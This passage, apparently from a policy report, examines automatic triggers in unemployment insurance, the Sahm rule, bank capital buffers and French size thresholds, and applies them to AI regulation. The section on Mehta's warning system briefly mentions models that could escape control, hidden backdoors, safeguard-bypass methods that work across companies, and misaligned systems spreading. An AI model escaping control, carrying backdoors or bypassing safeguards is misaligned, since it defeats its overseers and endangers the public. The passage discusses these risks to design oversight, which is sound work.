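To keep the benefits going in year 4, unemployment would have to rise to 9.9 percent. When the benefits end, payments stop at once, even for people partway through their extra weeks. For most of the period after the 2008 crisis, states could compare unemployment with its level three years earlier, but this only delays the cutoff. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, a rule like this would soon withdraw relief while unemployment was still high, because the high rate would have become the baseline.

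Since 1980, the insured unemployment rate has left out people receiving extended benefits. In a long slump, people use up their regular benefits and move to the extension, which lowers the rate and can end the extension.

*Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) describes how extended unemployment benefits ended in Minnesota in December 2020, after the official insured unemployment rate fell to 4.80 percent, just below the threshold. The rate would have been 7.41 percent and rising if it had included people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans claimed extended benefits in the final week. By April 2021, the programme had ended in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been using it.

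Extended Benefits can also start late. National unemployment didn't pass 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the recession. Bipartisan commissions recommended better triggers in 1980 and 1996, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis* (2025). States have little incentive to adopt the more responsive triggers because they normally pay half the cost. During the pandemic, 13 states adopted them only while the federal government paid the full cost.

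### Did Congress do better than a formula?

Congress has added temporary unemployment benefit programmes nine times, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber) simulated workers' employment histories in each state and applied 18 possible rules to the years 2001 to 2015 to see whether a formula would have done better. One group of rules added 13 weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent, rising in steps to 52 weeks at 8.5 percent.

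Congress's extensions covered about as many weeks of unemployment as those rules would have, and more of the help came when unemployment was high and vacancies were scarce. But this measure of targeting favours later payments. It counts a payment early in a recession as poorly targeted because unemployment is still low, even if the recipient has no other benefits left.

The totals also don't show when benefits were interrupted. Emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. Another lapse, in December 2020, lasted only days, but Bell and colleagues report that about 185,000 Californians couldn't claim again until March.

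In the simulation, automatic extensions cost almost nothing extra, because Congress ends up paying for a similar number of weeks without them. The main argument for them is therefore reliability. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues warn that future legislatures may not act as past ones did. That risk is greater with AI, because Congress is used to responding to recessions and might not respond to a slow fall in hiring.

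A bill introduced in 2025 by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Donald Beyer would set triggers at unemployment rates of 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5 percent. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* proposes that a fall in unemployment should end a tier of benefits only if the share of prime-age adults with jobs has also risen. That would prevent benefits from ending just because discouraged people had stopped looking for work.

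### The Sahm rule and its 2024 signal

Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, designed a faster trigger so that the government could send people money early in a recession. If *U* is the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months, the rule signals a recession when

*U* − (lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points.

The rule uses the change in unemployment, so it can be triggered while the unemployment rate is still low. It fits American recessions back to the 1950s.

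*The Sahm Rule Explained* (DatasetIQ, 2026) reports that the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13 percent in July 2024, 0.53 percentage points above its low of 3.60 percent. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported on the day the figures came out that Sahm was not concerned that a recession had begun. By April 2026, the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, and GDP had kept growing.

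Fortune (2024) reported that Sahm had warned a few days earlier that the rule was probably overstating the weakness, because immigration and the pandemic had changed the supply of labour. Suppose 1,000 people are in the labour force and 36 of them are unemployed. Ten more people arrive; four find work and six are still looking. Unemployment rises from 3.6 to about 4.2 percent, enough to trigger the rule, although nobody has lost a job.

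The signal also depended on rounding. The encyclopedia article *Sahm rule* notes that the commentator Mike Shedlock got 0.49 for July 2024 by starting from less heavily rounded unemployment rates. The Department of Labor (2016) dealt with a similar problem in Extended Benefits when it stopped truncating the look-back ratio for total unemployment at the second decimal place. A ratio of 1.096 fails the 110 percent test if truncated to 1.09 but passes if rounded to 1.10. A law with a numerical trigger therefore has to specify how the figure is calculated and rounded, as well as the threshold.

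The 2024 false alarm did little harm because no major spending depended on it. AEI's *Democrats’ Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration’s “Strongest Economy” Claims* (2024) points out that several bills would have used the rule to start paying benefits automatically. The 2025 Wyden–Beyer bill includes a national trigger at 5.5 percent unemployment, well above the July 2024 rate of 4.3 percent. That trigger would have avoided the false alarm but would not have fired until about half a year into the recession that began in December 2007.

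Applying the Sahm rule to each state would make it more responsive to local conditions but less accurate. In Chodorow-Reich and colleagues' simulations, state unemployment never fell in the six months after a national signal, and in about half of cases it rose by at least a percentage point. After state signals, it often stayed the same or fell, partly because early state figures are noisy and statisticians later revise them. A trigger for one occupation or industry exposed to AI would probably have the same problem.

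Another option is to add a second indicator. Economists Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez combine unemployment with job vacancies. Their rule usually triggers earlier than Sahm's, but still tends to do so after a recession has begun. Employ America, a research group, explains that people usually design such rules to avoid false alarms, so a recession can already be under way when a rule has not triggered.

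Sahm now worries about people looking for work when companies are hiring very little but laying off few workers. She told Fortune (2026) that policymakers might ignore these job seekers because they are watching for the technical signs of a recession. A rule based on national unemployment could miss, for example, the fall in hiring of young people in AI-exposed occupations.

### Bank capital: a formula that regulators may overrule

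After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, created an extra capital requirement for credit booms, called the countercyclical buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses. The buffer usually ranges from zero to 2.5 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Banks build it up while lending is growing too fast and can use it when the boom ends.

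The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) starts with total credit to households and businesses as a percentage of GDP. It estimates the ratio's long-term trend with a statistical filter that gives recent data more weight, then subtracts the trend to get the credit gap. The suggested buffer is zero if the gap is 2 points or less and 2.5 percent if it is 10 points or more. In between, the formula is

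suggested buffer (%) = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625.

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25 percent. The committee chose this indicator after comparing it with others, such as share prices, bank profits and the interest rates that companies pay. The credit ratio tended to rise smoothly above its trend before the most serious crises. Share and property prices often fell back towards their trends well before a crisis, which would have released the buffer too soon.

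The formula can fail when GDP falls. Suppose credit is 200 percent of GDP, on trend, and GDP then shrinks by 5 percent. The ratio rises to 210.5 percent without any new lending. If the trend hardly moves, the formula suggests the maximum buffer just when banks need to keep lending. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* prevents this by keeping the previous quarter's figure when real GDP is lower than a year earlier.

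The trend is also hard to estimate at the time. Suppose the credit ratio climbs to 160 percent and the filter puts the trend at 151. The gap is 9 points, and the suggested buffer is about 2.2 percent. If the ratio stays near 160 for several years, the filter may later put the trend for that same quarter at 156, even though the original data haven't changed. That would cut the gap to 4 points and the buffer to 0.6 percent.

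Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were about as large as the gap itself. The revisions came mainly from changes in the estimated trend rather than corrections to the data. In late 2001 and again in 2003, the formula would have required a buffer that later estimates showed was unnecessary, which would have slowed the recovery from the 2001 recession.

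Defenders of the gap can reply that it can be useful even when later estimates differ. The Basel Committee tested it using only data from before each date, as a regulator would have to, and it still warned of many crises. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms but concludes that the gap is a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. That supports using it as a warning, but the revisions are a bigger problem for a regulator who needs to know how much lending is excessive.

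The committee therefore tells regulators to calculate and publish the suggested buffer, but not to follow it mechanically. They should check it against other evidence and explain their decisions. This lets them ignore a false alarm caused by falling GDP. They could also ignore a real warning, because few people welcome tighter rules during a boom, but the public would see the suggested buffer and their reasons for rejecting it.

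Banks get up to 12 months' notice when the buffer rises, which gives them the time they need to raise capital. A cut takes effect immediately. A relief trigger should instead start quickly and end slowly. A safety trigger with a year's notice would be of little use because developers release new models every few months.

Some regulators now rely less on raising banks' capital buffers at the right time. A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024) describes a 2024 Basel Committee report that covers "positive neutral" buffers, which stay above zero even when risks look normal. Banks then have some protection if the indicator misses a crisis. AI law could similarly apply basic duties to every frontier developer and use triggers only for stricter duties.

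### Why so many French firms have 49 employees

Between 1995 and 2007, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from those years to show a bulge of firms just below the threshold and a sharp drop between 49 and 50 employees. American firms show no such bulge.

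They estimate that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Because the duties apply to the whole firm, hiring a 50th person adds 2.3 percent to the cost of all 50, or 1.15 salaries, on top of that person's own pay. A firm that would otherwise have grown slightly past 49 is better off stopping there. More productive firms accept the cost but employ fewer people than they otherwise would. The researchers put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on their economic model, but the drop at 50 is visible in the raw data.

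A revenue threshold for AI developers could create a similar incentive. Suppose the duties that apply above $500 million in revenue cost $5 million a year, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales. It would need another $25 million in revenue to cover the cost, so a company expecting between $500 million and $525 million would do better to stay below the threshold. The fastest-growing developers have little reason to hold back, because at fivefold annual growth, revenue rises from $400 million to $500 million in less than two months.

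Companies might still change the timing of their sales. California's threshold applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company on course for $510 million in 2027 could stay under it by postponing a $15 million contract until January. Its duties would then begin in 2029 instead of 2028, and it could release several models during the extra year. Checking the latest 12 months of revenue every quarter would greatly reduce the benefit of waiting.

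Companies might also change their structure. California counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't escape by moving sales to a subsidiary. But it might license its model to an independent company and record only the licence fee. The French rules show how hard it is to define size consistently. Labour, commercial, social security and tax law each used a slightly different count of employees. (The disputes over how to count platform users in the EU raised the same issue.)

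Increasing duties gradually would weaken the incentive to stay small. The bank buffer rises in a straight line as the gap grows from 2 to 10 points, so a small change in the gap never causes a large change in the requirement. A developer could similarly pay for more hours of outside testing as its revenue grew. Duties such as reporting a dangerous incident are harder to increase gradually because a company can only meet them or not.

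### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Basel Committee could base its 2 and 10 point thresholds on past banking crises. When Sahm published her rule in 2019, she had ten American recessions since 1953 to learn from, a small sample. Even if each signal had a one-in-five chance of being false, ten in a row would be correct about 11 percent of the time. Advanced AI has not caused mass unemployment or a catastrophe, so there are no past cases from which to set a threshold.

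Garicano and colleagues could see the bunching because they had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so a regulator could not detect from a statistical pattern that one had held its revenue down, and would have to examine individual contracts.

Recessions and credit booms end, but AI capability is unlikely to fall, so triggers that compare an indicator with its recent past are less useful for AI. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by 15 points a year, its gap from a straight-line trend would stay at zero, however capable the models became.

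Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the bank buffer to models that companies use internally. His "Capability Surge Index" would take the place of the credit gap, and officials would have to respond to it publicly but could use their own judgement. It mainly tracks how fast the leading developers' combined "effective compute-at-risk" is growing. For each model, this is

training compute × autonomy × reach.

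Autonomy and reach scores range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far, so if every leading model became twice as autonomous at once, their autonomy scores would stay the same. Mehta partly makes up for this by adding benchmark trends and by letting a dangerous result in a capability test tighten the controls immediately.

Relying on judgement carries different risks in regulating banks and AI. A bank regulator who raises the buffer unnecessarily can cut it again the next quarter, but an AI regulator who wrongly dismisses a warning can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Without past cases, though, setting a fixed threshold also relies largely on judgement, made earlier and with less information. Mehta proposes testing his system with exercises in which one team plays the attackers and another the defenders. These could show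 whether officials respond in time, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level.

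## How could several indicators be combined into one trigger?

A trigger can require all of its indicators or any one of them. California's full duties apply to an AI developer only if it passes thresholds for both compute and revenue, while Alex Bores's proposed AI Dividend would begin if any one of three economic conditions held. Requiring all the indicators makes a trigger more likely to miss a real change, while accepting any one makes false alarms more likely.

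### Requiring both, or accepting either

Suppose that two indicators each flag 80 percent of the cases in which a dangerous capability is present and 10 percent of the cases in which it is absent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. If the trigger requires both indicators, it flags 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of dangerous cases and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of harmless ones. If either indicator is enough, the trigger misses a dangerous case only when both indicators miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. It therefore catches 96 percent of dangerous cases but also flags 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent of harmless ones.

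The chance that an alarm is true also depends on how common the danger is. If 50 of every 1,000 cases are dangerous, the average results are:

| Rule | Dangerous cases flagged (of 50) | Harmless cases flagged (of 950) | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both of two | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Either of two | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |
| Any two of three | 44.8 | 26.6 | 63% |

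Requiring both indicators misses 18 dangerous cases and accepting either misses 2, which average to the 10 that one indicator misses. The false alarms under the two rules also average to the 95 from one indicator. The harm from relying on one indicator is therefore always halfway between the harm from the two rules, so one of the rules is always at least as good. In this example, accepting either indicator does less harm than requiring both if a miss is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false alarm, and requiring both does less harm below that ratio.

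A third independent indicator helps more, because requiring any two of three produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on a single indicator. But accepting any one of many indicators makes false alarms more frequent. If each of Bores's three conditions had an independent 10 percent chance of being met in a year without AI displacement, the dividend would start by mistake in 27 percent of such years.

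### Errors that come together

Real indicators are rarely independent. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for computing power, which in turn produces better AI (You and Bye). An investment boom can push up several parts of this loop at once. Developers train larger models, builders put up data centres, and newly funded start-ups buy more AI services, even if the latest models can do little more than the previous ones.

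Suppose there is a boom in one harmless case out of ten. During a boom each indicator gives a false alarm 55 percent of the time, and otherwise 5 percent of the time, so its overall rate is still 10 percent. The chance that both give a false alarm is then

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² ≈ 3.3 percent,

more than three times the rate for independent indicators. If the two still catch 64 percent of dangerous cases together, only about half of their alarms are true, down from 77 percent.

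Several indicators can also miss the same model for the same reason. A model that its developer keeps secret adds nothing to sales or user counts. If one dangerous model in ten is secret, no combination of those indicators can catch more than 90 percent of dangerous models.

A second indicator helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. A test of cyberattack capability and a payroll series share few sources of error, but that is partly because they measure different things.

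### Which triggers would have fired between 2023 and 2026?

Past data can show how early some illustrative triggers would have fired compared with April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's reason that software makers needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a later model, Mythos 5.1, as still limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

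| Illustrative trigger | When it would have fired | Compared with April 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | March 14, 2023 (GPT-4) | 37 months before |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate above $10 billion | About April 2025 | 12 months before |
| ECI of 150 | August 7, 2025 (GPT-5) | 8 months before |
| ECI of 155 | December 11, 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4 months before |
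| ECI of 160 | April 23, 2026 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 16 days after |
| Combined run rate above $100 billion | About July 2026 | 3 to 4 months after |
| US unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Not by November 2026 | No signal |
| Strong productivity reading on Stanford's tracker | Not in the May or July 2026 readings | No signal |

The ECI dates come from the record Epoch AI compiled in September 2026. The revenue dates are interpolations. For the first revenue date, Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* shows OpenAI's revenue growing from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion in August, and Anthropic's from $1 billion to $5 billion by July. Unemployment never came close to its threshold in 2026. Fortune gave the rate as 4.3 percent in June, and it was 4.0 percent in November.

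The compute threshold fired three years early, but it was not very selective. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025 and could not rule out another 22. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that could require developers to report their own figures would get a more accurate count.

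The timing of an ECI trigger depends heavily on the threshold. The record ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so moving the threshold by five points moves the date by about four months. Here that was the difference between a useful warning and a late one. Requiring more statistical certainty also delays the trigger. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1, with a 90 percent interval from 153.0 to 157.2. A law that waited for a model whose whole interval was above 155 would have been triggered 12 weeks later, by GPT-5.4 Pro.

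The comparison makes the indicators that did well look better than they are, because it uses thresholds chosen after the outcome was known. Any steadily rising quantity, such as the world's stock of solar panels, will have passed some value four months before any given event. Nobody could have written the 150-point threshold into law before GPT-5, because Epoch AI defined its scale by setting GPT-5's score at 150. One restricted release is also too little evidence to estimate how often a trigger would miss an event or give a false alarm. The unemployment trigger didn't fire, but that isn't necessarily a miss, because it is meant to detect mass unemployment and there was none.

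The table shows how combining indicators changes when a trigger fires. A rule that requires several indicators can't fire until the last one meets its threshold. Requiring both an ECI of 155 and $100 billion in revenue would have delayed the trigger from December 2025 to July 2026, and adding the unemployment condition would have kept it from firing. A rule that requires only one of the listed indicators would have fired in March 2023.

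### Investigations, graded responses and overrides

A law can avoid some of this trade-off by using a cheap indicator to open an investigation and a better one to decide whether to act. Suppose that either of the two indicators in the first example opens an investigation, and that investigators identify 95 percent of the dangerous cases they examine and wrongly flag 2 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 cases, they would examine about 229 and act on 49, of which 46 would be dangerous. They would miss only 4 of the 50 dangerous cases, compared with 18 if the law required both indicators. Investigating 229 of every 1,000 cases is a lot, but frontier AI has few developers, so a regulator could probably afford it.

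The EU's compute threshold works a little like this, because a developer that crosses it can still argue that its model is an exception.

The strength of the response can also depend on how many indicators have crossed their thresholds. If one has, the policy might require extra reports; if two have, it might require an outside audit or a delay before release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also increases the response in steps, but every step depends on the unemployment rate alone, so a deep recession unrelated to AI could trigger more than one. A second indicator could be most useful at the top step, where the response is meant to last.

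Thresholds also need scheduled revision because the indicators change. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Claude Fable 5. By September, Epoch AI had revised these to 161.7 and 162.5. Claude Fable 5 would have triggered a threshold of 161 in June under the scores published at the time, but GPT-5.5 Pro would have triggered it in April under the revised scores. When Epoch AI changed its method in November, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart. A law could specify which version of an index applies until the next review, and require officials to convert the threshold whenever the scale changes.

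The new method also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 percent. A law could use the same approach to state how sure officials must be that a model has passed a threshold, and 50 percent might be enough for a mild duty.

Finally, an expert body could be allowed to override the trigger, as bank regulators can with the countercyclical buffer. It could stop a false alarm caused by a change in a survey question, or act on a danger that no indicator covers. But experts' decisions can follow politics, and Mehta cites American financial regulation as a sign that this happens even in mature systems. Regulators tightened their framework for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

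### A warning system modelled on bank regulation

Mehta's own proposal, which includes the Capability Surge Index, combines most of these designs. It has two layers.

The reporting layer is meant to get warnings to people who can act on them. Company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model could escape control, security breaches, and hidden flaws such as backdoors. A government coordinator would sort the reports by severity and send each to a working group for that kind of threat. That group would already have agreed on its first steps, such as disconnecting a model from the network.

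The coordinator would also look for patterns across companies, which no single company has the data to notice. One signal would be the same method of bypassing safeguards working at two or more companies within one reporting period. Another would be several companies crossing a danger threshold at about the same time. Such patterns may reveal a shared weakness, which could do much more damage than a weakness at one company.

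In the other layer, three measures determine how strict the controls on each model must be:

- Effective compute-at-risk, the product of training compute, autonomy and reach, behaves like a "both" rule, since one low score makes the whole product small. A very capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, although someone could connect it to other systems quickly. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for the most capable models.
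- Testing hours count for more when the testers are independent and have better access. With Mehta's illustrative weights for access, 1,000 hours from a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team can examine the model's internals, but as only 200 if it can only send the model questions.
- A robustness score measures how consistently a model keeps to its safety rules when people attack it or conditions change.

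High compute-at-risk, little testing or low robustness would each lead to stricter controls, such as more audits or slower deployment. The usual level of control would follow trends over weeks or a few quarters, so a company would gain little by keeping one model just under a threshold.

Companies could still manipulate the scores. Banks have lowered their measured risk by choosing favourable assumptions for their own models. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank's own figure can't fall below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and would have companies disclose both their own result and the standard one.

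Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. AI capability doesn't appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check, and no central bank can step in after a misaligned system has spread. He also raises the objection that his measures are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. In response, he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and calibrating the measures through exercises. That is reasonable, but until they are calibrated, the three measures are too uncertain to use in deciding whether a company may use a model. The reporting layer depends on them much less and could start sooner, although the American agencies that Mehta would put in charge currently can't require companies to report.

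A coordinator with that power could also abuse it, for example by punishing a company that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta would restrict how the coordinator could use the data and have its authority expire unless legislators periodically renewed it.

### Should any trigger be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams, saturated benchmarks meant to last for years and attracted users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of specifying thresholds in advance. People also dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The researchers would instead use indicators to organise a continuing assessment.

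The history is weaker evidence than it seems because no one had set a required response to those milestones in advance. Governments may have done little because they did not have to make a decision.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block action altogether, as it has in climate negotiations. AI developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has passed one. The paper offers an alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", which Dutch flood planners and the American military use. A government following it would build abilities that help in many futures, such as paying benefits quickly or isolating a compromised network, and adjust its plans as evidence arrived.

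The main reply is that governments often prepare badly when they leave decisions until a crisis. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American workers' rights group, describes a cycle of "never fixing UI [unemployment insurance] outside of a crisis". NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* notes that when the pandemic began, Congress had to create three new programmes while record numbers of claims were reaching agencies whose funding was at a 50-year low. Bores compares his dividend to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

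Relief, like insurance, is easier to agree on before a shock, when few people know whether they will need it. Developers may also find a testing duty easier to accept before one of their own models is about to trigger it. An early commitment leaves less to argue about, though it doesn't prevent every dispute, as Zalando's lawsuit over its user count shows.

The two sides are closer than the phrase "trip wires" suggests, because Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for reassessing policy, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. People could still dispute whether this trigger had been met, because AI completes most of Google DeepMind's code changes but only a few of them with little human help.

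People still disagree about what should happen if officials don't act. A law could give them 30 days to publish a decision after a threshold is crossed, with a stated duty taking effect if they miss the deadline. Officials could still use their judgement, but delay would no longer be the easiest choice. This default is easiest to defend when a mistake can be reversed with little harm, as with an extra report or a temporary benefit. Mistakenly blocking a release does more harm, but a developer can't withdraw downloadable weights once they are public, so some safety triggers might also justify a short automatic delay.

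### What data would these triggers need?

Between March 2025 and March 2026, members of Congress introduced six bills to assess or address AI's effects on work. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that the bills' main priorities are better data and worker training. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace.

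That problem is most serious for the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Bloomberg Government's *Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill* (2025) reported that the bill would require major companies and federal agencies to disclose AI's effects on their jobs. Employers would decide for themselves whether AI was the cause, as they do on New York's layoff form, and publicity would give them another reason not to mention AI.

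The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would instead add questions to federal surveys about how people use AI at work and which occupations it affects most. Experts told a Senate subcommittee in July that the biggest change may be in the tasks people do rather than mass unemployment, according to an article posted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. If they are right, a trigger based on unemployment would not activate while many people's work changed, but surveys about tasks could detect the change.

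Goldschlag lists eleven reforms, most of which would build on existing surveys and records. Several would help with relief triggers:

| Reform | What it would measure | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Which jobs are growing or shrinking, by industry and place | Someone must still decide which jobs are exposed to AI |
| Add AI questions to the federal survey of job openings and turnover | Hires and layoffs at firms that use AI | Firms judge the cause themselves |
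| Link firms' survey answers on AI to records of their employees | Employment, hires and departures at firms that use AI | Misses firms that stop hiring before they adopt AI |
| Combine the national directory of new hires with workforce data | Hires and unemployment claims by industry, place and type of worker | Doesn't identify the cause |
| Link university records to workforce data | Graduates' employment by degree and year | Covers only graduates |

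Occupational records and employers' answers would be useful together because they fail for different reasons. A recession could reduce hiring in an occupation exposed to AI even if AI played no part, while an employer could hide AI's role in a layoff. If both sources pointed to AI, the evidence would be much stronger than if only one did.

Safety triggers need data from inside AI companies, which labour surveys don't provide. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. It recommends standard reports to governments and outside auditors on indicators such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvement in algorithms. The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose models are best at AI research.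 A regulator can't identify those companies without some of the same data, so it might have to start with a simple compute threshold and ask every developer above it for a basic report.

Governments would need years of data to estimate how often a new trigger gives false alarms. Even if an indicator gave none in 20 quarters, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent a quarter, since an indicator with that rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of giving none over that period. The data are most useful if collected before AI has large effects, while officials can still be fairly sure that an alarm is false.
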